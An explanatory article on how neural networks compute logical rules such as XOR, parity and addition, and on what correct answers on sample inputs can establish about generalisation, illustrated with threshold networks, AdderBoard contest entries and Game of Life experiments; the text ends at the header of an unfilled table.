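# Neural networks that reproduce logical rules: whether they can be read as programs and whether they generalise beyond their training examples

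## How a neural network can compute a logical rule

An artificial neural network is a calculation that chains together many small units. Each unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and outputs a value that depends on the total. A logical rule assigns an output of true or false (1 or 0) to every combination of true-or-false inputs, and its truth table lists those outputs row by row. Getting a network to reproduce a small rule is not hard. A person can pick the weights by hand, or a training procedure can find them from examples. It is much less clear whether anyone can then read the weights as a program, whether that program is the one a person would have written, and how strongly correct outputs on tested inputs suggest correct outputs on untested ones.

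### Threshold units

The link between neurons and logic goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They reasoned that because a nerve cell either fires or does not, its firing can stand for the truth of a statement. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, trace neural networks to this simplified neuron but note that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology.

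Its usual form today is the threshold unit. It has inputs x₁ to xₙ, a weight for each, and a threshold θ, and its output is

y = [w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ]

where the square brackets mean 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 2, a two-input unit computes AND. Lower the threshold to 1 and it computes OR. NOT takes a single input with weight −1 and threshold 0: the sum is 0 when the input is 0, which reaches the threshold, and −1 when the input is 1, which does not.

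In McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 neuron, excitatory connections counted towards the threshold, but a single active inhibitory connection blocked firing. They gave nets for OR, AND and "A and not B", but none for NOT alone, because nothing in their system fires without input. A net without loops can therefore compute only expressions that are false when all their parts are false. Allowing negative weights and thresholds of zero or below removes this restriction.

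Threshold units can reproduce any truth table if their weights can be negative. Each row whose output is 1 gets a unit that fires only on that row, and an OR unit combines the results. For the row 1, 0, 1, the unit is [x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2]. McCulloch and Pitts made essentially this observation for every row except the all-false one, and later researchers translated whole logic programs into networks. However, a rule on 20 inputs has 1,048,576 rows, and if half of them have output 1, this method needs over half a million units.

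### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

XOR, or parity, is the rule that is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. For two inputs, that means exactly one. Suppose a single threshold unit computed it. The four rows of the truth table would then impose four conditions:

- 0, 0 must give 0, so 0 < θ
- 0, 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ
- 1, 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ
- 1, 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ

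Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so the last condition fails for every choice of weights.

The lecture notes *The XOR Problem* also show geometrically why a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. The four inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. The two corners where XOR is 1 are diagonally opposite, as are the two where it is 0. The diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5), so no line can separate the two pairs. Of the 16 possible rules on two inputs, only XOR and its complement cannot be computed by a single threshold unit.

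Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) noted in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network whose inputs connect directly to its output tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. This is an obstacle to computing XOR, which requires the same output for the inputs that overlap least. The remedy is a hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output and computes something new for the output to use.

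### Two networks for the same rule

Network A has two hidden units:

h₁ = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1], h₂ = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2], y = [h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1]

Network B has one, and its inputs also connect directly to the output:

h = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2], y = [x₁ + x₂ − 2h ≥ 1]

Both give the right answer on all four rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | A: h₁ | A: h₂ | A: y | B: h | B: x₁ + x₂ − 2h | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
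| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B is a design that Rumelhart and colleagues published. Their version uses thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 1, but this doesn't change the output when every input is 0 or 1.

A and B follow different steps. A computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. B adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are on, which gives x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Both networks contain the same AND unit (h₂ in A, h in B), but only A has a unit whose value means "at least one input is on".

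### What "it computes XOR" can mean

A claim that some network computes XOR can have three quite different strengths.

The weakest claim that a network computes a rule is that it gave the right outputs for the inputs tried. If the rule is XOR and those inputs were 00, 01 and 10, an OR unit would pass the same test. Each untried row of the truth table doubles the number of rules that fit the results, so ten untried rows leave 1,024 possible rules.

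Functional equivalence is a stronger condition, requiring the network and the rule to give the same output on every input in a stated domain. For two-input XOR, four checks are enough to establish it. For 30 inputs, the table has more than a billion rows. A rule about strings of any length has no finite table, so establishing equivalence requires an argument instead.

The strongest claim is that the network follows the same procedure inside. A and B are functionally equivalent on 0-or-1 inputs but reach their answers by different steps, so no test of outputs on that domain can tell them apart. McCulloch and Pitts noted that indefinitely many differently wired nets realise any given expression, and they wrote, with psychiatrists in mind, that "inference from any sample of overt behavior to nervous nets is not unique".

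Two systems that follow the same procedure compute the same function, and two systems that compute the same function agree on any examples from its domain. The reverse inferences, from matching examples to the same function and from the same function to the same procedure, each require extra evidence.

### Reading a network as a program

In a trivial sense every network is already a program, namely a long list of multiplications, additions and comparisons. Nobody who asks to read a network as a program wants that list. They want something like this, for network A:

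```
at_least_one = x1 OR x2
both         = x1 AND x2
y            = at_least_one AND NOT both
```

A readable program has named intermediate quantities, so a person can say what each internal value stands for. Its operations are explicit, so the person can work out each value from the ones before it. It is also short enough to follow. A network can meet some of these requirements and miss others. In the row-by-row construction, every unit has a clear meaning ("this row occurred"), but a patternless rule on 20 inputs would need half a million units, too many for anyone to read. A compact network has few units, but its internal values can fail to match any condition a person can name.

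### Training

Most networks get their weights from training rather than by hand. The standard method, gradient descent, starts with small random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers and measures the error E, commonly half the sum of (target − output)². It then changes each weight w by −η · ∂E/∂w, a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process. The learning rate, η, scales the step.

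Threshold units do not work here because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes an output of 0 or 1. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and does not show which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart and colleagues instead used a smooth version of the step, the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum plus a constant called the bias. The function rises gradually between 0 and 1 without reaching either, so they set targets of 0.1 and 0.9.

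Their method, backpropagation, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. An output unit with output o and target t has the error signal (t − o) · o(1 − o). A hidden unit's error signal is o(1 − o) times the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Each weight then changes by the product of the learning rate η, the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's output.

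They trained a network with B's layout on XOR, and after 558 sweeps through the four rows it had learned the rule, but it worked differently from B. Its hidden unit had a weight of −6.4 from each input and came on only when neither input was on. It then switched the output off through a weight of −9.4. The direct connections, at −4.2 each, switched the output off when both inputs were on. This solution is readable enough, but only because somebody checked when the hidden unit came on and named it "neither".

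Trained units need not behave like logic gates. In another task, three hidden units had to represent eight distinct patterns. Codes of 0s and 1s would have been enough, but the trained network used the value 0.5 for some patterns. Training can also get stuck. In hundreds of XOR runs, the group saw two failures, both with an output of 0.5 for two of the four input combinations. They took this as a sign that getting stuck rarely matters, which was fair for their small problems but may not hold for others.

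That XOR network was trained on the whole truth table, so no unseen examples remained to test it on. For larger rules, researchers usually split the examples into a training set, used to adjust the weights, and a test set, which is never used in training. High accuracy on the test set shows that the network did not merely store its training examples.

How much a test shows about generalisation depends on where its inputs came from. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if they differ systematically. For example, if a network is trained to compute the parity of random strings of up to 20 bits, new random strings of up to 20 bits are in-distribution, while 40-bit strings are out-of-distribution. Correct answers on the 40-bit strings would be length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on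 inputs longer than any in training. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets measures only in-distribution performance.

### Transformers

The networks above take a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, characters or bits) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. For each position, an attention layer scores the positions it can use, turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and uses those proportions to average vectors computed from the scored positions. It then adds this average to the position's own vector. A feedforward layer passes each position's vector through a small network with hidden units, using the same weights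 at every position. To compute the parity of a string, attention therefore has to combine information from the bits before a feedforward layer can use it. If attention is spread evenly over n bits, flipping one bit changes the parity but moves the average by only 1/n, so the difference that later layers must detect shrinks as the string grows.

### Cellular automata and Rule 150

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells. At each step, the same fixed rule updates every cell based on its neighbourhood. In the simplest family, the grid is a single row of 0s and 1s, and a cell's next value depends on itself and its two immediate neighbours. That makes eight possible neighbourhoods and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs, listed from neighbourhood 111 down to 000 and read as a binary number, so rule 150 is 10010110. Wolfram Science's *Rule 150* describes it as adding the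 values of the three cells modulo 2, which is three-way XOR. Starting from a single 1, the row becomes 111, then 10101, then 1101011.

The rule is convenient for experiments because the same eight-row truth table applies to grids of every size. If a network applies one small set of units at every cell, checking those eight rows is enough to determine its output on a grid of a million cells. The checks are much less informative if the network takes in the whole grid at once, with separate weights for each cell.

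Rule 150 also separates networks A and B. Wire a third input, with weight 1, into every unit that already receives x₁ and x₂, and leave everything else alone:

| Neighbourhood | Rule 150 | A with a third input | B with a third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

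The two networks give the same output for every combination of two inputs, but with three inputs they disagree, only on 111. A test that omitted that row would pass both networks, so training on Rule 150 with a row withheld is an interesting experiment.

For three inputs, A needs another hidden unit, h₃, which turns on when all three inputs are on, and the output y = [h₁ − h₂ + h₃ ≥ 1]. Rumelhart and colleagues found this pattern in networks they trained on parity, where the hidden units count the active inputs and feed the output with alternating signs. B is already correct for three inputs, but it does not compute parity in general either. With a fourth input added in the same way, B is right on 15 of the 16 rows. On 1111 its sum is 4 − 2 = 2, so it outputs 1 where parity is 0.

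## What correct answers on a sample of inputs establish

Network B, extended to four inputs, would pass a parity test that left out 1111. With more inputs, an incomplete test can miss far more wrong rules. A rule on n bits has 2ⁿ rows, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5. If a tester checks 20 of the 32 rows and the network gets them all right, 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit.

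The 20 rows give no reason to expect one output over the other on any unseen row, because 2,048 of the 4,096 rules that fit them output 1 there and 2,048 output 0. To predict the output, the tester has to assume something about the rule. For example, if the output depends only on how many inputs are on, there are 2⁶ = 64 candidate rules, and six rows, one for each count from 0 to 5, are enough to identify the right one. But the tester needs grounds other than the 20 rows for that assumption, because nearly all of the 4,096 rules violate it.

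### The error rate after N correct answers

A tester can put an upper bound on the network's error rate without assuming anything about the rule. Let ε be the probability that the network gets a random input wrong. If N inputs come independently from the same source, the network gets them all right with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). This upper bound equals 5% when εN = ln 20, or about 3. If the network gets all N right, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N.

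AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers, shows how many errors a sample can miss. Its maintainer, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, accepts both trained and hand-built networks. His verification script tests each one on 10,000 random pairs of integers from 0 to 9,999,999,999, plus ten edge cases, and a network passes if it gets at least 99% right. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs. A perfect score on the random pairs puts the error rate below 0.03%, so about 3 × 10¹⁶ pairs could still be wrong, though the true number may be zero. A network that only just passes probably gets around 10¹⁸ pairs wrong.

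The script uses a published seed, 2025, so it always generates the same random pairs. This makes results easy to reproduce, but the 3/N rule holds only if nobody used the test pairs to train or choose the network. A contestant who tries many networks on those pairs and submits the best one breaks that condition.

### Why random pairs miss long carries

A low error rate is less reassuring when the errors fall on one kind of input. When adding numbers, the obvious candidate is a sum with a long carry. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the units column produces a carry, and each of the other nine columns sums to 9, so it passes the carry on. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9. A carry that starts in the units column and runs through all ten digits therefore has probability 0.45 × 0.1⁹ = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that 10,000 random pairs of numbers include one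 such carry is about 1 in 220,000.

Considerably shorter carries are rare too. A carry can start in any column, which gives these figures:

| Columns the carry crosses after its first | Share of all pairs | Expected number in 10,000 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 0.3% | 31.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.027% | 2.7 |
| 5 or more | 0.00225% | 0.225 |
| 9 | 0.000000045% | 0.0000045 |

A network that adds correctly unless a carry crosses five or more columns would get 2.25 × 10¹⁵ pairs of numbers wrong, yet it would have about a four in five chance of answering every pair in a random sample of 10,000 correctly.

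Real networks have trouble with carries. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model whose loss on cascading carries was hard to reduce. The first model in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) also failed on them, and changing random digits in the training data so that more columns summed to 9 fixed the problem. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found related errors in four large language models, which appeared exactly where looking one digit ahead is not enough to resolve the carry.

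This is why the AdderBoard script adds its ten edge cases, which include boundary values and the longest carry chains. They would expose the imaginary network. Circuit testers use the same approach. In *Complete Test Sets And Their Approximations* (2018), tests derived from a circuit's structure reached corner cases much more often than random tests did. But we can't estimate an error rate from passing such tests, because they are chosen deliberately rather than at random.

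The investment firm Paradigm ran a separate contest with the same mix of problems. The pass mark was 9,900 correct out of 10,010, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, so a network could fail all ten edge cases and still qualify. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reports a perfect score for a small transformer trained on data deliberately filled with long carries. That score means the network got every edge case right. The extra carries don't weaken the 3/N rule, which depends only on where the test pairs come from. But Zarechnev also shrank the network in twelve steps and checked each version on the same benchmark, and this repeated use of the test does weaken the rule.

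### Choosing one rule from many

Luckily, the cost of choosing among candidates is easy to calculate. Suppose training selects a rule from a finite class H, which contains |H| rules. Any particular rule with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Adding these probabilities over the whole class, the chance that at least one such rule fits is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

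m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For example, let H contain 2¹⁰⁰ rules, one for each string of 100 bits. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, so m is about 7,230. With 95% confidence, any rule in the class that fits that many random examples has an error rate of at most 1%. The class has more than 10³⁰ members, but the formula uses only the logarithm of its size, so doubling the class adds only about 69 examples to m. Unlike the 3/N rule, this bound holds even if training picked the rule for fitting these same examples.

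The bound is useful only if the class is substantially restricted. There are 2^1,048,576 rules on 20 bits, and for a class containing all of them the formula gives about 73 million examples, although the full truth table has only 1,048,576 rows. The bound is also of little use for ordinary networks. A network with 205,000 32-bit weights has 2^6,560,000 possible settings, so the bound requires roughly 455 million examples. This particular guarantee needs that many, but training may not.

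Exact correctness is harder still, even for simple rules. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that systems meant to reason deductively should aim to be right on every input, and they give a case where learning from random examples is extremely inefficient. The task is to compare two m-bit numbers, and the candidate rules are "left ≥ right" and "left > right". A single threshold unit can compute either rule with the same weights (powers of two, positive for the left number and negative for the right), using a threshold of 0 for ≥ and 1 for >.

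The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ for random m-bit numbers. For 32-bit numbers, that is about once in 4.3 billion examples. György and colleagues prove more generally that if two candidate rules disagree with probability p, every learner given fewer than 1/(2p) random examples fails to identify at least one of them with probability at least 1/4. About 1/p examples, times a factor that grows with ln|H|, are enough, where |H| is the number of candidate rules.

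A single example with two equal numbers would settle the question. More generally, György and colleagues show that if a single threshold unit can compute a rule on d bits, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which one training method learns exactly that rule. The method places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. But whoever picks the examples must already know the rule. György and colleagues also warn that a multilayer network would probably do badly with the same few examples.

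### When the inputs come from somewhere else

All these bounds weight each error by how often the input that causes it occurs in the test distribution. The same network can have a very different error rate on inputs from another distribution.

The imaginary adder that fails when a carry crosses five or more columns has an error rate of 0.00225% on random pairs. With the same weights, its error rate is over 99.99% on pairs where the first number is random and the second brings the sum to a round total, such as 3,141,592,654 + 6,858,407,346 = 10,000,000,000. In this example, the units digits sum to 10 and every other column sums to 9, so the carry from the units passes through every other column. All but about 1 in 100,000 such pairs have a carry that crosses at least five columns. György and colleagues make the general point that being accurate under every possible distribution of inputs is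 the same as being right on every input.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, looked at inputs outside the training range altogether. They consider two processes that could have produced some noisy measurements. Inside the range, the processes differ by a root-mean-square amount g. There are n measurements, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Any method of guessing which process produced the data is right with probability at most

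Φ(√n · g / 2σ)

for at least one of the two processes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, this is Φ(0.5), or about 69%. As the gap shrinks, it approaches the 50% of a coin toss.

The difference outside the range doesn't enter the formula and can be arbitrarily large. Holding back some measurements for validation doesn't help, because they come from the same range. The truth-table argument needed the unseen rows to be completely unrestricted, but here the problem arises with just two smooth candidates.

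A polynomial with powers of x up to 9 stays within about 1% of sin(x) between −π and π, but at x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 800. Aguilar and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, with five hidden layers of 256 units, to predict sin(x). One network received x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Their training losses were indistinguishable, and both had an error of 0.3% between −π and π. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was 0.3%.

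The experiment supports the formula less than it may appear to. The data had no noise, and Aguilar and colleagues say that the formula places no limit on that case. The second network also had the answer among its inputs, so its success is hardly surprising. Still, training loss alone gave no reason to prefer either network.

In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues chose between periodic features, two polynomials and plain x in 300 trials. They chose the periodic features in 81.3% of trials when they used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, and in every trial when they used points just beyond the training range. The second method requires data from outside that range.

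### Finite tests that settle every input

Some finite tests do establish correct behaviour on infinitely many inputs. They work because the tester knows something about how the system is built.

Correct answers on a limited set of inputs can prove that a sorting network works on all inputs. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, not a neural network. Each comparison takes the numbers on two wires and puts the smaller one on the upper wire. According to the zero-one principle, a sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s correctly sorts any numbers. With ten wires, 1,024 tests are enough, although ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders.

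We can see why from a faulty network with three wires that compares the top two numbers and then the bottom two. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, which has 2 and 1 in the wrong order. If we replace 1 by 0 and both larger numbers by 1, the input becomes 1, 1, 0 and the output 1, 0, 1, which is still wrong. The replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so choosing the smaller number and then replacing it gives the same result as replacing both and then choosing the smaller. Every failure on ordinary numbers therefore has a matching failure on 0s and 1s.

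The principle applies only to programs made of comparisons. A program that counts the 1s in its input and prints that many 1s after the 0s would pass all 1,024 tests without being able to sort anything else. So passing the tests doesn't establish that a neural network can sort other inputs, unless someone also shows that it is made of comparisons.

A similar guarantee exists for finite-state machines. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its output and next state. A machine that reports whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". In 1978, Tsun Chow published a way to build test suites for these machines when the tester knows the maximum number of states. The suite contains strings that exercise every transition of the intended machine, each followed by strings that produce different outputs from different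 states. If the machine under test may have up to k more states than the intended one, the tester inserts every string of up to k symbols between these two parts.

For parity with at most two states, three test strings are enough, provided the machine restarts before each one:

- 00 must produce 0, 0
- 100 must produce 1, 1, 1
- 110 must produce 1, 0, 0

At the start, the machine outputs 0 when it reads 0. After a 1, it outputs 1 when it reads 0, so it must have changed state. Because it has only two states, the remaining outputs determine where every transition leads, so the machine is correct on strings of any length.

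The guarantee fails if the machine can have a third state. For example, a machine that enters an extra state after reading 11, and then outputs 0 whatever comes next, passes all three tests but fails on 111. Allowing for one extra state takes six strings (000, 010, 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110), and the suite roughly doubles in size with each further state.

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of internal numbers. On a real computer those numbers have limited precision, so the network is a finite-state machine. But ten 32-bit numbers have 2³²⁰ possible combinations, and a test suite that allowed for that many states would be too long to run. To justify a shorter suite, a tester would need evidence from inside the network that it uses far fewer states.

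### Whether trained networks meet such a condition

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, examined how many examples it takes to identify a rule within a given class. They call a set of examples a certificate if every rule in the class that agrees with the target on those examples agrees with it everywhere. The three parity strings form a certificate for machines with two states, but not for machines with three.

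A certificate is a set of examples on which correct answers guarantee that any network in a given class computes the rule on every input. Allowing slightly larger networks can make the smallest certificate as large as the rule's whole truth table. The proof starts with a network of threshold units, at least two layers deep, that computes the rule, and adds one unit. The new unit fires on exactly one input pattern and is connected to the output strongly enough to override the other units, so the new network is wrong on that pattern and right on all others. There is one such network for every pattern, and each example exposes only one of them, so a certificate must include every pattern, even for rules that had small certificates before the extra unit was allowed. For transformers, allowing one more attention head and six more numbers per position has the same effect.

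The proof relies on networks deliberately altered to fail, and training might never produce similar ones. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. The training targets included the carries and intermediate sums, which helped the transformers a lot. Each transformer had to pass two fixed checks without error, each covering up to 20,000 number pairs. For every pair, the checks included the correct sum and every version of it with one bit changed.

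Some of them still failed on new pairs:

| Length of each number | Transformers with errors | Median errors among those | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 | 163,840 |
| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 | 3,145,728 |
| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 | 58,720,256 |

Five errors in 3.1 million examples is well within what a statistical guarantee would allow, but errors this rare are hard to find. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit transformers failed on the same test example, so exposing them all takes ten examples, and a tester would have to know which ten. With random sampling, a tester would need 3,010,601 examples, nearly the entire test set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten transformers.

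Testing only the inputs where errors seem likely helps somewhat, but it can miss a faulty model. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis narrowed the search to correct sums and sums with a mistake in one of the three highest bits. At 10 bits, this smaller set contained 90.3% of the inputs on which at least one transformer failed. At 12 bits, it contained 80.0%, and one faulty transformer made no errors on the set.

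The other 140 10-bit transformers may still be incorrect, because the test covered only about 0.15% of the possible combinations of two numbers and a proposed sum. It used a quarter of the number pairs, and every incorrect sum it included had a single wrong bit. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training favours certain rules strongly enough to make small certificates possible.

A network's design can limit what it computes enough that a finite set of checks shows it is correct on every input. Sharing one set of units across all cells does this for the cellular automaton Rule 150. Recursive neural programs, which split a problem into smaller copies of itself, can also make a finite set of checks sufficient.

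## Whether training finds the solution a person would build by hand

Someone who sets a network's weights by hand knows how the network works, and that knowledge can replace a lot of testing. A hand-built network also proves that its architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) can compute a given rule, but not that training will find weights that do so. Researchers have both hand-built and trained networks for several small tasks. The trained networks usually differ from the hand-built ones in size or method, and some don't compute the rule at all.

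### Two ways to add ten-digit numbers

AdderBoard is a contest that ranks hand-built and trained transformers separately. Papailiopoulos started it after asking two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could for ten-digit addition. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and Codex's had 1,644. By mid-April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-built entry had 10, both with perfect scores. Zarechnev reported a trained network with 57 parameters in March, but it was not on the April list.

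The 10-parameter entry uses so many compression tricks that it is hard to follow. A 36-parameter entry, which the leaderboard credits to the contestant alexlitz, has a clearer design. Its author explains it in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The network treats the whole sum as one number and writes it out, highest digit first.

The network has to work out each digit's place value. A marker (the start of the text, the plus sign or the equals sign) comes before each number, and leading zeros keep the markers exactly 11 positions apart. One attention head attends only to the markers and subtracts ln 10 from a marker's score for every position of distance. Attention exponentiates these scores to get its weights, so each further position divides the marker's weight by 10. Digits in the same column of the two numbers are the same distance from their own markers, so the head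 aligns them by giving both the same power of ten.

The network then multiplies each digit by its power of ten. A second attention layer averages the results over all N positions, giving a minus sign to the output digits already written. The average is therefore the amount still to be written divided by N. The network can't easily multiply by N, so it divides the candidate digits by N instead and picks the closest.

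In a two-digit version, the place values of 58 + 67 are 50, 8, 60 and 7, which total 125. To find the hundreds digit, the network compares 125 with 50, 150, 250 and so on, which are the midpoints of the ranges for 0, 1 and 2. The closest is 150, so it outputs 1. That leaves 25, which it compares with 5, 15, 25 and so on. The closest is 25, so it outputs 2. The remaining 5 is halfway between 4.5 and 5.5, so the design has to round up at the last digit.

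No step in this method computes a carry, but one number inside the network must hold the entire sum. That takes at least 11 decimal digits of precision, and ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. The author doubts that training could find this solution, partly because its very large output values would make training unstable and partly because almost nobody trains at that precision.

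The trained adder's method is closer to the one children learn at school. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* shows how an earlier, 67-parameter version of Zarechnev's network works. The network represents the ten digits as points on an arc, with larger digits higher up. Attention averages the points for the two digits in a column roughly equally, so the height of the average encodes their sum. A feedforward layer then detects whether the sum reaches 10. Zarechnev's network also reads and writes the units digit first, so it can start before it has dealt with the higher columns, whereas the hand-built network has to account for every carry before it writes anything.

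### Why the parameter counts are hard to compare

The gap between 10 and 62 parameters seems to come from having to learn the solution, as Papailiopoulos explains it, but the numbers depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. The contestant who submitted the 36-parameter adder gets 95 for the same network by counting every non-zero entry, 36 by ignoring parts that only copy a value, and 28 by reusing some of the digit values. The code for *TinyAdder*, the same contestant's entry, includes a version with 9, which the contestant admits is pushing the rules.

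AdderBoard counts a value once, no matter how often the network reuses it, and leaves out fixed position codes. Paradigm counts frozen parameters and most stored constants too. Zarechnev's total of 57 leaves out ten frozen values, four of which set the position code.

Both records are also only the smallest networks found so far. Zarechnev compared his 57 parameters with hand-built adders of 36 to 40 and put the overhead of training at 1.43 times. Against the 10-parameter entry, the same trained network's overhead is 5.7 times. The records also depend on the contest's rule that entries must be transformers. Liu guesses in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a recurrent network would need fewer than ten parameters, since one neuron could hold the current digit and another the carry.

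The leaderboard shows that, under one set of rules, people can currently build smaller adders by hand than they can train. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to gradient descent. Measuring that requires an experiment that compares hand-built and trained adders with the same architecture.

### A trained adder without logic gates

Primozic's *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network that adds two 8-bit numbers and drops any carry out of the top bit. He expected its units to act as the logic gates of a standard adding circuit. This was reasonable, because the output unit of a small trained network in his companion post, *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, acts as an AND gate once its output is rounded. The unit gives each of two inputs a weight of 1/3, so its total is 2/3 when both are on and at most 1/3 otherwise.

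A two-bit version of the task shows what he expected and what he found. Call the numbers a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, with the low bit last. A circuit of gates computes

low = a₀ XOR b₀, carry = a₀ AND b₀, high = a₁ XOR b₁ XOR carry

For 11 + 01, which is 3 + 1, the low bit is 1 XOR 1 = 0, the carry is 1, and the high bit is 1 XOR 0 XOR 1 = 0. The answer is 00, because 4 doesn't fit in two bits.

The other method first adds everything up as an ordinary quantity:

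S = 2a₁ + a₀ + 2b₁ + b₀

It then computes each output bit from a wave in S, and the bit is 1 where the wave is positive. The wave is −cos(πS) for the low bit and −sin(π(S + ½)/2), which has twice the period, for the high bit.

| S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For 11 + 01, S is 4 and both bits are 0, as before. The two methods agree on all 16 inputs, but no value in the second stands for the carry. Both 01 + 01 and 10 + 00 give S = 2, and after that step nothing distinguishes them, although only the first has a carry. Someone looking for a carry unit in this network would not find one and might wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned to add.

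Primozic's trained network worked largely in the second way. It had layers of 12, 10 and 8 units and 422 parameters. In one first-layer unit, three neighbouring bits of each input number had weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the unit added those bits in proportion to their place values. Its output rose and fell in a wave as the total increased. The later layers mainly combined these waves and sharpened them towards the two target values.

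He had made this solution easier to reach. For the first layer, he designed an activation function (the function a unit applies to its weighted sum) that rises and falls, so that a single unit can compute XOR. Retraining with a sine function gave much the same result, but an activation that only rises might have led to a different solution. During training, he also periodically rounded weights that were already close to simple values, which made the pattern visible.

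The network was probably correct, though the check he describes falls slightly short of proof. He says he tested all 32,385 possible input combinations, but two 8-bit numbers form 65,536 ordered pairs, or 32,896 if order doesn't matter.

### Big enough to hold the rule, too small to learn it

Conway's Game of Life allows a fairer comparison of the sizes of hand-built and trained networks than AdderBoard does. It is a cellular automaton on a square grid, where each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A cell with three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) worked out a minimal network for this rule by hand and then tried to train networks of the same design.

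It's easy to see how such a network can work. Let N be the number of live neighbours, let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if not, and let t = 2N + c. The cell is alive at the next step exactly when t is 5, 6 or 7. The units Springer and Kenyon used output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them can compute

h₁ = max(0, t − 6), h₂ = max(0, 6 − t)

whose sum is the distance between t and 6. A third unit computes max(0, 1.5 − h₁ − h₂), which is positive only for 5, 6 and 7, and a final unit pushes the result close to 0 or 1. Each of the first two units has nine weights and a constant, the third has three numbers and the last has two, which makes 25. The network applies these same few units at every cell. For predicting n steps ahead, the minimal design has 23n + 2 weights.

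Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of each size on a million random boards and counted a run as successful only if the network was always right. At the minimal size, 3 of the 64 one-step runs succeeded, and none of the runs for two or more steps did.

| Steps ahead | Weights in the hand-built network | Width at which over half the runs succeeded | Weights at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
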